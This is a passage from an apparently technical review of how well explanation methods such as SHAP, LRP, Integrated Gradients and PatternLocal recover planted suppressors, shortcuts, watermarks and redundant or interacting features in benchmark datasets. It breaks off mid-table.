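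The pattern method can also make the opposite error. Suppose a classifier ignores the lower left blob and predicts the label from the upper left one. The lower left pixels still vary with the label, and therefore with the classifier's output, so the pattern method marks them. By the model-based standard, this is the kind of mistake that Zhou and colleagues said no explanation should make. A high score on this benchmark is good evidence that a method avoids suppressors, but not that it describes the model.

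### Tetris pieces on smoothed noise

In XAI-TRIS, the smoothed backgrounds create suppressors without any separate distractor. Clark and colleagues blur independent noise with a filter whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. If we ignore the edges of the image, the correlation between the noise in two pixels at distance d is then

$$\text{correlation} = e^{-d^2/400}$$

The noise in neighbouring pixels has a correlation of 0.9975. By the two-feature formula, subtracting one neighbour reduces the standard deviation of a pixel's noise by about 93%. Subtracting a pixel eight steps away, the width of one block in the larger pieces, still cuts it roughly in half. Subtracting another pixel of the same piece would cancel the signal along with the noise, so the most useful pixels for cancelling noise lie outside the piece.

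Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They applied their sixteen explanation methods only to images classified correctly by every model that could learn the task, so wrong predictions cannot have caused the poor explanations.

In most cases, explanations were worse and more variable on smoothed noise than on independent noise. But the signal strength α also differed between backgrounds, because the team chose it separately for each. The table gives the accuracy range across the models.

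| Task | α, independent noise | Accuracy | α, smoothed noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pieces | 0.03 | 87.9–90.1% | 0.02 | 99.9–100% |
| Signal multiplies the noise | 0.64 | 85.8–100% | 0.04 | 89.2–98.5% |
| Moving pieces | 0.575 | 88.9–100% | 0.375 | 99.5–100% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 99.9–100% | 0.1 | 100% |

With fixed pieces, accuracy was about 10 points higher on smoothed noise although the signal was a third weaker, as we would expect if the models were cancelling noise. Explanations usually got worse, so this is also the kind of hidden failure a graded series should reveal. But the signal strength α changed along with the correlation in every task except XOR, and a weaker signal might itself make the planted pixels harder to identify. α also fell by about a third with moving pieces, which Clark and colleagues name as the clearest case of added false marks.

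A cleaner test would keep α fixed and widen the blur in small steps. Clark and colleagues point out that the blur's width controls the strength of the suppression, but they used only one width for the large images. XAI-TRIS therefore compares only two levels of correlation and cannot show at what level explanations begin to fail.

The choice of score matters more than usual here because the most useful suppressor pixels lie close to the piece, and the earth mover's distance only lightly penalizes importance placed there. This probably helps explain why Clark and colleagues saw the largest effect of smoothing when they measured the share of importance inside the piece.

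Blurring the background creates suppressors, but it also makes the edges of the pieces stand out, so the Laplace edge detector's lead on smoothed noise does not show that suppressors caused the poor explanations. Clark and colleagues advise caution about their moving pieces because these were so conspicuous. *Feature salience* later compared the effects of suppression and conspicuousness, using watermarks on photographs, and found that conspicuousness had a much larger effect.

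Explanation quality also depended on the model. With moving pieces on smoothed noise, the fully connected network reached 99.5% accuracy and the convolutional network 100%, but the convolutional network's explanations were much better. With fixed pieces in the multiplied and XOR tasks, the fully connected network's explanations were relatively better. A user comparing the models only by accuracy would have no reason to expect these differences.

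PatternNet, which applies the pattern idea to each neuron of a network, was one of the best methods on the linear images. On XAI-TRIS it did poorly when the pieces moved, but it was among the best in the XOR task, where both pieces appear in the same place in every image. This suggests that PatternNet mostly reproduces what the training images have in common. Wilming and colleagues had already noticed that its heatmaps for single images closely matched its average heatmap and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain.

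### Removing the correlation first

If correlated noise causes the problem, one remedy is to remove the correlation before training. Whitening does this with a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of whitening and a related technique, partial regression, on a small, 8 × 8-pixel version of XAI-TRIS. They trained new models on the transformed images, required at least 80% accuracy, and applied the same sixteen explanation methods.

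Three of the transformations, all designed to keep each new pixel close to the original, brought the average scores nearly back to the level for independent noise. Partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part that the other pixels cannot predict, helped less. Cholesky whitening also helped less. It processes the pixels one after another, so its result depends on their order, and Clark and colleagues tried only one order, left to right and top to bottom. The improvement also varied between explanation methods.

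In the two-feature case, the ranking is reversed. Only partial regression gives the second feature a weight of zero, and the three transformations that worked best on images all leave it with some weight. The reason is easy to see if we write out the new first feature:

$$x_1' = x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

This is the best model from the start of the section. Partial regression cancels the noise before the data reaches the model, so the model needs no other feature. The suppressor still affects every prediction, but through a feature that is still named x₁. An explanation that gives all the importance to this new feature is correct about the new model, but it will mislead a reader who takes the feature to be the original x₁ about how the prediction was made.

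The same problem affects the other transformations. Each new feature mixes the original ones, so the new second feature contains some of x₁ and therefore some information about the label. Assigning importance to it is no longer clearly a mistake, even by the data-based standard. Clark and colleagues warn that whitening mixes informative and uninformative components when there are more underlying signals than features, and that this could make explanations worse. They also note that partial regression's success does not extend beyond two features.

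Another practical drawback of whitening is that it requires training a new model. It may help a researcher learn which pixels are related to the label, but it can't explain a model that a hospital or bank already uses.

### Correcting the explanation afterwards

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* corrects a model's explanation without changing the model. The method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as LIME's. It then collects training records, gives more weight to those that resemble the input, and calculates how each feature varies with the approximation's output across these records. This applies the pattern method to one neighbourhood at a time. PatternLocal uses the approximation's output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

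The paper illustrates the method with an XOR problem that includes a suppressor. There are two independent signals, u₁ and u₂, and the label is positive if they have the same sign. A distractor d contaminates both:

$$x_1 = u_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = u_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The best model cancels the distractor and multiplies the results, (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Its gradient is u₂ for x₁, u₁ for x₂ and u₁ − u₂ for x₃. When u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, the gradient is −1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor gets half of the total absolute importance. If the signals and the distractor all have variance 1, multiplying this gradient by the feature covariance matrix gives −1, 1 and 0, so the suppressor gets no importance.

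The paper presents this as a proof for any round neighbourhood, but the calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when only records near one input are selected. In a very small neighbourhood the features are almost uncorrelated, and PatternLocal returns nearly the same proportions as the gradient. Even with a bell-shaped neighbourhood whose standard deviation is 1, the same as that of the signals, the result is proportional to −1, 1 and 1, so the suppressor still gets a third of the importance. Users therefore have to choose between a wide neighbourhood, which removes the suppressor, and a narrow one, which better describes the model near the input. In the paper's simulation the suppressor's importance was almost zero, probably because the neighbourhood was wide.

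On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods in the XOR task and with moving pieces. But with moving pieces on smoothed noise, it did no better than the edge detectors and sometimes did worse. The edge detectors lost their advantage on the brain scans with artificial lesions. In the paper's examples, these lesions had no clear edges, and PatternLocal's marks matched them better than LIME's did.

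These scores are probably higher than users could achieve, because the paper tuned every method's settings to bring its explanations as close as possible to the planted pixels, and real data has no planted pixels to tune against. The paper used separate images for tuning and testing and treated every method the same way, but the tuning may still favour PatternLocal, which has its own settings in addition to those of the approximation it starts from. PatternLocal also needs training records similar to the one being explained, and it works best when the same pixel means roughly the same thing in every image. That is a reasonable assumption for brain scans taken from a standard angle, but not for ordinary photographs.

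## Shortcuts and conspicuous marks

Unlike a suppressor, which usually keeps helping a model on new data, a shortcut stops helping once an accident of the training data disappears. If a cancer centre stamps its X-rays with a tag and a general hospital does not, a model can predict cancer from the tag, and it will look accurate until someone uses it elsewhere. Developers hope to catch such models by finding importance on the tag in their heatmaps. This works only if the tag gets much less importance in the heatmaps of models that do not rely on it.

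### The horse watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's behaviour. The paper compares a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image patterns and passes the summary to a linear model. It tests both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

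LRP's heatmap for the network highlighted the horse and rider, while its heatmap for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which the benchmark's makers had overlooked.

An experiment confirmed the suspicion raised by the heatmap. When the team erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Erasing the tag changed neither the deep network's prediction nor its heatmap.

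Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped heatmaps automatically and found a shortcut they had missed by eye. The deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the pictures, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes another deep network trained on the same benchmark. An LRP heatmap assigned high importance to the watermark in a horse picture, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the network used the watermark as a shortcut. The heatmap alone justifies that conclusion only if LRP would not have highlighted the watermark in a network that didn't use it.

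### Artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues used their random labels to produce many models that were certain to rely on a planted artefact. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, using a blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark as the artefact. Seventy networks passed 95% accuracy, and nearly all the importance in their heatmaps should have fallen on the altered region.

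None of the five attribution methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance on the artefact when the artefact covered 40% of the image. Assigning importance at random would have scored 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score. The methods were better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that a model had relied on its absence.

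Three further experiments were graded series. In the first, Zhou and colleagues followed the networks through training, when any rise in accuracy had to come from greater reliance on the artefact. In the second, they varied the artefact's visibility. In the third, they varied the share of original labels they kept from 50% to 100%. As that share rose, the birds themselves became more useful and the artefact less necessary. All 120 networks in the third series stayed above 95% accuracy.

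Only SHAP on watermarks behaved roughly as it should. The importance it gave the watermark rose during training and fell as the birds became more informative, while most other combinations of method and artefact showed weak trends or none. However, SHAP gave larger watermarks more importance, even though the networks had to rely on the small ones just as much. This is a weakness because people need the most help with artefacts they can hardly see.

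The results for text were worse. In the beer reviews where only "a" and "the" predicted the label, a network with over 97% accuracy gave these articles 8.6% of its attention (the weights with which it combines the words), only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. This may be partly because the network mixes each word with its neighbours before weighting it, so a heavily weighted noun may carry information from the article before it. Models that first select a few words and then predict from those alone did much better, and nearly all the words they selected were articles. But when only half of each review had informative articles, they also selected some of the uninformative ones.

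Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining a real model, in which developers train models that must use a known feature and check that the explanation method finds it. This is sensible, but a method that highlights every watermark, whatever the model does, would pass. The dry run therefore also needs models that ignore the feature.

### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included such models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class. To check what a model had learned, they added the mark to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these pictures switched to the marked class, they counted the model as a shortcut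 model. If fewer than 10% switched, for every class and every mark, they counted it as normal.

They then generated explanation heatmaps for pictures with the tag and measured how similar each was to an ideal heatmap showing only the tag. On their measure of visual similarity, identical images score 1 and two random images score close to 0. Each cell gives the shortcut model's score first and the normal model's second.

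| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation (a filtered gradient) | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The tag stood out for both kinds of model. When the plain gradient was applied to dogs, the tag stood out slightly more for the models that did not use it. The methods had difficulty revealing the blurred background at all.

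A developer who doesn't suspect a tag may only have pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of shortcut and normal models on such pictures and concluded that the difference would not alert anyone. On hand X-rays, however, three of the four methods gave similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. This difference is hard to interpret, because the heatmaps of two normal models might differ just as much after retraining.

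Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a more basic problem with the similarity measure. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known shortcut, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.

The user study is easier to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating with SmoothGrad heatmaps was 4 for normal models and 3 for shortcut models, compared with 4 for both without any explanation. The heatmaps may have made people more cautious about the shortcut models, but not enough to reject them. The only median below 3 came from people who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV, which tests whether a model is sensitive to a concept the user names,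 so the user must already have a good idea of the shortcut.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

*Feature salience* examines the horse story directly, using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues made three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent white watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it did not help predict the label. In the third, the training photographs had no watermark. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five sets of starting weights, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the AUROC for telling dogs from cats.

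| Watermark in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the shortcut mattered. When the team broke the link between watermark and label, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79. It fell less on photographs without watermarks, probably because a missing watermark shifts the model's output toward "cat" for every animal, which leaves the ranking of the photographs mostly intact.

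The team then took each clean test photograph, made a copy with the watermark, and explained both. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image, so 1 means that these pixels got no more importance than the rest. The watermark covered 12% of the image, so a value of 2 means that it received about a quarter of all the importance. These are the averages for photographs with the watermark:

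| Method | Shortcut models | Half-of-each models | Models that never saw a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the copies without the watermark, the five attribution methods assigned values between 1.0 and 1.2 to the same pixels. Across all three kinds of model, whether the test photograph had the watermark accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training accounted for only 2 or 3%.

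That last figure slightly understates the methods' ability to detect the shortcut. The calculation pools photographs with and without the watermark, and the gap between those two groups is much larger than any other difference. The means and standard errors in the paper's supplement imply that, among watermarked photographs alone, the difference between shortcut and half-of-each models accounts for roughly 10 to 20% of the variation. The shortcut therefore has some effect, but the results for the two kinds of model still overlap heavily.

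All five methods gave the watermark the most importance in the third kind of model, which never saw a watermark in training and so cannot have learned to use one. Results from the first two kinds alone would be less damaging, because a defender could say that both had learned something about the watermark. The shortcut models used it to recognise dogs, and the others may have used it as a suppressor, to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. An auditor who flagged every model above some level of importance would flag the third kind first.

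Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps' attributions are "largely independent of the actual model", but their data do not fully support this. The models trained without watermarks had never learned to ignore them. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the photographs had the watermark, and to 0.85 when most of the dogs did, most likely because the watermark pushed these models towards "cat". If so, the watermark affected their output, and by the model-based standard it was correct to assign it some importance. The practical conclusion still holds, because a highlighted watermark does not show that a model learned a shortcut.

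### Brightness as importance

Clark and colleagues repeated the study with the colour code reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value instead of the brightest. The pictures contained the same information and the models performed almost identically. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked region less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in the models trained without watermarks, where it showed no visible change. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the region more importance when the watermark was present.

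The usual baseline of zero may explain this for Integrated Gradients. Zero is black in the normal encoding, so a white watermark is far from the baseline and tends to score high. When the encoding is reversed, zero is white and the same watermark is close to the baseline. Part of the apparent preference for conspicuous marks is therefore a side effect of the baseline, which users can change.

A second study used a shortcut that was not tied to a location in the image. Clark and colleagues described each pixel in 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles by hue, lightness and saturation. In the shortcut version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The models relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it no longer matched the label. The team measured how much of the importance the explanations assigned to the lightness values.

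Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whichever version the model had trained on. If the scores had reflected how much the models relied on lightness, darkening and brightening should have had similar effects in the shortcut models, because both were equally useful clues. Deconvolution showed this pattern, giving lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only for the shortcut models. Since the shortcut here was much stronger than the watermark, weak reliance is unlikely to explain the other methods' results.

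These results come from small convolutional networks with default settings, one shortcut strength and one watermark opacity. They are also hard to reconcile with the results on bird photographs, where SHAP's importance on the watermark fell as the watermark became less necessary to the models. Conspicuousness cannot explain that fall, because the watermark's appearance did not change. The difference may be because the bird models at one end of the series had to depend completely on the watermark, while the cat and dog models never gained more than a few points from it. A grid of datasets that varied the watermark's opacity and its link to the label separately would show how strong a shortcut has to be before it affects the heatmap more than the watermark's appearance does.

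### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, also used marks that appear only after training, and extended the idea to tables and text. They suspected that some explanations work backwards from the model's output, finding features that correlate with it instead of features that produce it, which they call explanatory inversion. To provoke it, they trained a model on clean data and then added to the test data a feature that correlated with the answer. In tables, they overwrote an irrelevant column with a noisy copy of the target. In pictures of circles and squares, they lit one pixel in the corner of every square. In sentences that the model should classify by the words "apple" and "banana", they added "peach" to 95% of the positive sentences.

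Their inversion score combines two quantities:

$$\text{inversion score}=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}}$$

F is a faithfulness score based on how much altering the features marked as important changes the model's output. R, unrelated to the R² of the watermark study, measures how closely changes in a feature's importance follow changes in the model's output when one perturbs that feature. The added feature raised the inversion score in all 15 combinations of model and explanation method, by between 0.4 and 17.5 percentage points. In the tables, the rise was larger when Tan and colleagues tied the feature more closely to the answer or added more such features.

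The inversion score is questionable because R can penalise a correct explanation. If we increase a feature by 1 in a linear model with independent features, its SHAP score and the output both change by its weight. These changes are perfectly correlated, so R is 1 and the inversion score is at least 0.71, even though the explanation is correct. Comparing the explanations with the planted features is more trustworthy. In the tables, the added column lowered the similarity between the explanations and the correct answer by 4 to 5 percentage points, which is a real but modest loss.

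The proposed repair, Reproduce-by-Poking, changes each feature slightly without altering the prediction and records the average change in the feature's importance, δ. It then divides the original importance by 1 + λδ, where λ is a setting chosen by the user. In the tables, this recovered about 2 to 7 points of similarity to the planted features. It had less effect on the rise in the inversion score caused by the added feature, which shrank by an average of 1.8 points but grew in 4 of the 15 combinations.

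The repair's formula reduces importance scores that fluctuate, so a wrong score that stays steady keeps its full value. If a bright watermark gets roughly the same importance each time someone slightly perturbs the picture, Reproduce-by-Poking will not correct that score.

### Can signs or comparisons recover the difference?

Defenders of attribution can point out that Clark and colleagues discarded the signs by taking absolute values before averaging. A watermark with scores of +3 and −3 on two pixels counted as 6, although its total effect was zero. With signs kept, the watermark's total for "dog" should be positive in a shortcut model and near zero in a model that had learned to cancel the watermark. It may have been negative in the models that had never seen one.

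With the right baseline, signed scores must recover the difference. Suppose we apply Integrated Gradients to a watermarked photograph, with the same photograph without the watermark as the baseline. Only the watermark's pixels differ, so they receive all the importance, and their signed scores add up to the change in output that the watermark causes. But this requires knowing about the watermark, and anyone who knows about it can get the same number by erasing it and running the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

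Another reply is that heatmaps contain more information than people can see. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones for each of three planted artefacts. They then trained a classifier to identify which kind of model had produced a single heatmap, and tested it on new models. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on a dataset of simple flat shapes and 99 to 100% on one of three-dimensional shapes. On the second dataset, it succeeded even with pictures that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the affected class, where the heatmaps showed nothing obvious to a person. These results show that attributions carry some trace of what a model learned. The method is less useful as a detector than the paper's title suggests, because the classifier was trained on dozens of models with the same shortcut it was meant to detect.

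Comparing a few models is more practical. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) examined whether models for hair colour, fluid around the lungs and Alzheimer's disease used a person's sex as a shortcut. For comparison, they trained a second model for the same task on balanced data and a third to predict sex. They ranked the regions of the image by their importance to each model. They then removed whatever the balanced model's ranking could explain from the other two rankings and correlated the remainders. This should also remove much of the effect of conspicuous regions, since those tend to rank highly for the balanced model too.

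With strongly biased training data, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Achara and colleagues then weakened the shortcut in steps by raising the share of training images that broke the link, from 0.5% to 40%. The correlations fell to around zero for the chest X-rays and below zero for the faces. Because the test images stayed the same, the change must have come from the models. However, the method needs records of each person's sex and enough data to train a balanced model. Anyone who has both can also compare the model's accuracy between groups, which exposed the shortcut in this study too. The heatmaps add a location for the shortcut, but there is no ground truth to check it against because nobody planted the signs of sex in a chest X-ray.

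Two other graded tests give mixed support. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests a method that traces a prediction back to regions of the training images. As a planted patch became more common in training, the model mistook more patched ships for dogs, and a growing share of the most important pixels fell inside the patch. Some of that growth is expected, since more of the training images had a patch to highlight.

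*Hide and Seek* (2026) raised the rate of a planted shortcut from 0 to 100% in eleven steps and measured the importance assigned to the genuine concepts in the picture, which should fall as a model relies more on the shortcut. For one concept-based method on photographs of faces, importance instead tended to rise as accuracy on clean images fell (correlation −0.84). At the 100% level, where the classifier's accuracy on clean images had collapsed, the method gave the genuine concepts arbitrarily large weights.

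## Redundant features, interactions and many features

An explanation can be wrong even when no feature is misleading. Two features may carry the same information or be useful only in combination, and both problems get harder to handle as the number of features grows.

### Splitting the credit between copies

A weather table might list the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. To study this kind of redundancy in steps, designers mix a feature xᵢ with independent noise Z:

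$$x_j = \alpha x_i + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z$$

If xᵢ and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, then xⱼ does too, and its correlation with xᵢ is α. The features are unrelated at α = 0, and xⱼ is an exact copy of xᵢ at α = 1.

Suppose a model outputs 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are independent, and someone adds a column x₂ that partly copies x₁, to a degree set by α. The model ignores the new column, so its predictions stay the same. When all three features equal 1, observational SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.6(1 − α/2), x₂ a score of 0.3α, and x₃ a score of 0.4.

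| α | x₁ | x₂ (ignored by the model) | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Once α passes 2/3, x₃ overtakes x₁ as the most important feature, although neither the model nor its predictions have changed. The scores of x₁ and x₂ always add up to 0.6, so a reader gets the same answer at every step by grouping related columns, but not by looking only at the top feature.

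Interventional SHAP gives 0.6, 0 and 0.4 at every step, because the model does not use x₂. But when x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, a retrained model might split the weight between them and output 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.4x₃. Its predictions would be identical, but interventional SHAP would rank x₃ first. This change in the explanation is correct, as it was for the retrained bank model in the first section.

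Redundancy also causes trouble for people who use Shapley values to decide which features to keep. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. Once we know X₃, the other two add no information about the outcome. If X₁ and the noise added at each step have variance 1, and the value of a set of features is the variance in the outcome that it explains, the Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, so the two redundant features get 39% of the credit.

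Retraining the model without one feature at a time has the opposite problem. Dropping either of two exact copies doesn't change the model's performance, so both score zero, however important their shared information is. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasts, planted two equally noisy copies of a signal among six irrelevant features and measured how much of the pair's joint value each method credited. Two ways of dividing the credit gave different results for the redundant pair, but the difference disappeared when the planted correlation was only 0.20.

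### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a score for how steady an explanation is:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

Here Δ, the drift, is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small, harmless changes. An explanation that never changes scores 1, and an average distance of 1 gives a score of 0.5. Versions of the index cover noise in the input, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data, and the passage of time.

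The redundancy version rests on the axiom that, as α approaches 1, the explanation for a redundant pair should approach the explanation for the pair merged into a single feature. To compare the two, the paper's main definition deletes the second copy's score. In the example above, the merged feature should score 0.6, but an even split leaves only 0.3 after the deletion, so the distance is 0.3 and the index is 0.77. But the paper's appendix treats equal scores for two copies as perfectly consistent and gives them an index of 1. Adding the copies' scores together before the comparison would remove the contradiction.

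Sengupta and colleagues then raised α towards 1 on synthetic data. The scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input) departed substantially from a reference line, 1 − α. But they say that a reliable method need not follow this line, so the departures are weak evidence of failure. Only MCIR, the team's own method, had almost no drift at any α, but its drift is zero by construction.

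The most informative result is a comparison of a real explanation with three dummy explanations. The usefulness of each explanation was measured by how well a simple model could predict from its top-ranked features.

| Explanation | Stability over time (ERI) | Usefulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The average explanation, for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
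| A constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The constant is perfectly stable but not faithful, like the blank explanations in the Madagascar audit. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their table supports only the claim that it is not sufficient, since the least stable explanation was the most useful.

The index also does not reliably identify noise. On recordings of brain activity, the published drift for random explanations corresponds to a stability over time of 0.996, higher than the 0.977 for Integrated Gradients. One SHAP drift is negative, which is impossible for a distance. I would not use these figures to rank methods.

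### Useless alone, decisive together

*InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of interaction. Redundant features are worth less together than the sum of what each is worth alone, while synergistic features are worth more. XOR is the extreme case of synergy. Suppose we flip two coins and the label is 1 if exactly one shows heads, and 0 otherwise. If we know only one coin's result, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if we know both, we know the label.

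Methods that test one feature at a time can fail on both interactions and redundant features. Suppose the label is whether two coin flips match. If we train a model on each coin alone, both coins score zero. If we instead start with both coins and remove one, each turns out to be essential, but the same procedure gives zero to each of two exact copies of a useful feature.

Shapley values average over both procedures, so they split the credit equally between the two coins, and also between two copies of a feature. The two explanations are identical, even though we need both coins and only one of the copies.

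This equal split also depends on how the method hides a feature. Suppose heads is 1, tails is 0, and both coins show heads, so the label is 0. If SHAP hides a coin by averaging over its possible values, the expected label stays at 0.5 until the second coin is revealed, and each coin gets −0.25. If SHAP instead replaces a hidden coin with 0, revealing the first coin raises the label to 1 and revealing the second lowers it back to 0. Averaged over both orders, each coin gets zero, the same as a feature the model ignores.

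One remedy is to report interactions separately from the effects of single features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tests this approach on eight formulas, including XOR and one with correlated features. It runs every test twice. The first run uses the true formula as the model, so any error must come from the explanation method. The second uses models trained on slightly noisy data, which adds the models' own errors, including interactions that are absent from the true formulas.

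### Boolean formulas

The University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* have 12 true-or-false features and contain each of the 4,096 possible combinations exactly once. In the XOR dataset, the label depends on the first two features, and an extra column lists the relevant features for every row. Because the table includes every possible input, a network with 100% accuracy on it must follow the planted rule, whereas a model tested on only some inputs might have learned a different one.

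Tritscher and colleagues, who made the datasets, tested eight explanation methods. The University of Würzburg's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of their paper, reports that many methods failed on plain XOR. Even on formulas that were easier to explain, explanation quality fell quickly as the formulas became more complex.

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, extended the test to ten random formulas for each number of variables from 3 to 10. They trained a network to 100% accuracy on every formula and explained its output for every possible input.

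Their ground truth is a feature's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features we must change before changing this one alters the output. In "A or B" with both true, changing A doesn't alter the output until we make B false, so k is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations and this ground truth. A divergence of 0 is a perfect match.

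| Method | AND and OR only, 3 → 10 variables | NOT and XOR allowed, 3 → 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 → 0.046 | 0.021 → 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.047 → 0.075 | 0.071 → 0.105 |
| Plain gradient | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.128 → 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.094 → 0.175 | 0.139 → 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 → 0.206 | 0.160 → 0.303 |

The error of most explanation methods grows with the number of variables, but accuracy stays at 100% throughout and so doesn't reveal the failure. Allowing NOT and XOR increases the error of the Shapley-based methods far more than that of the plain gradient, which was already mediocre without them.

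The ranking of the methods is less convincing. B-ReX is the team's own method and is designed to estimate responsibility, which is also the ground truth. Shapley values measure something else. In the formula "A or (B and C)" with all three true, each feature has a responsibility of 1/2, so the correct explanation divides the credit equally. Exact Shapley values, calculated from an all-false starting point, are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, because A alone can make the formula true. The divergence is 0.08 with base-2 logarithms, although the Shapley values are correct by their own definition. That is close to the average of 0.094 for Shapley values on the smallest formulas.

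KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to a sample of feature combinations, has a separate problem. When the team repeated the original Würzburg test, Shapley values picked out the relevant features for 88% of inputs on an AND formula and 69% on XOR, while KernelSHAP did so for only 7% and 2%. KernelSHAP did almost as badly on AND as on XOR, so XOR cannot be the main cause. A more likely cause is that Captum, the software library the team used, samples too few combinations for 12 features by default.

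### One behaviour at a time

*XAI-Units* tests simpler behaviours than random formulas do, and its hand-built networks make it easier to see why a method fails. The table shows the mean squared error of five methods on six of its units.

| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients | Input × gradient | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
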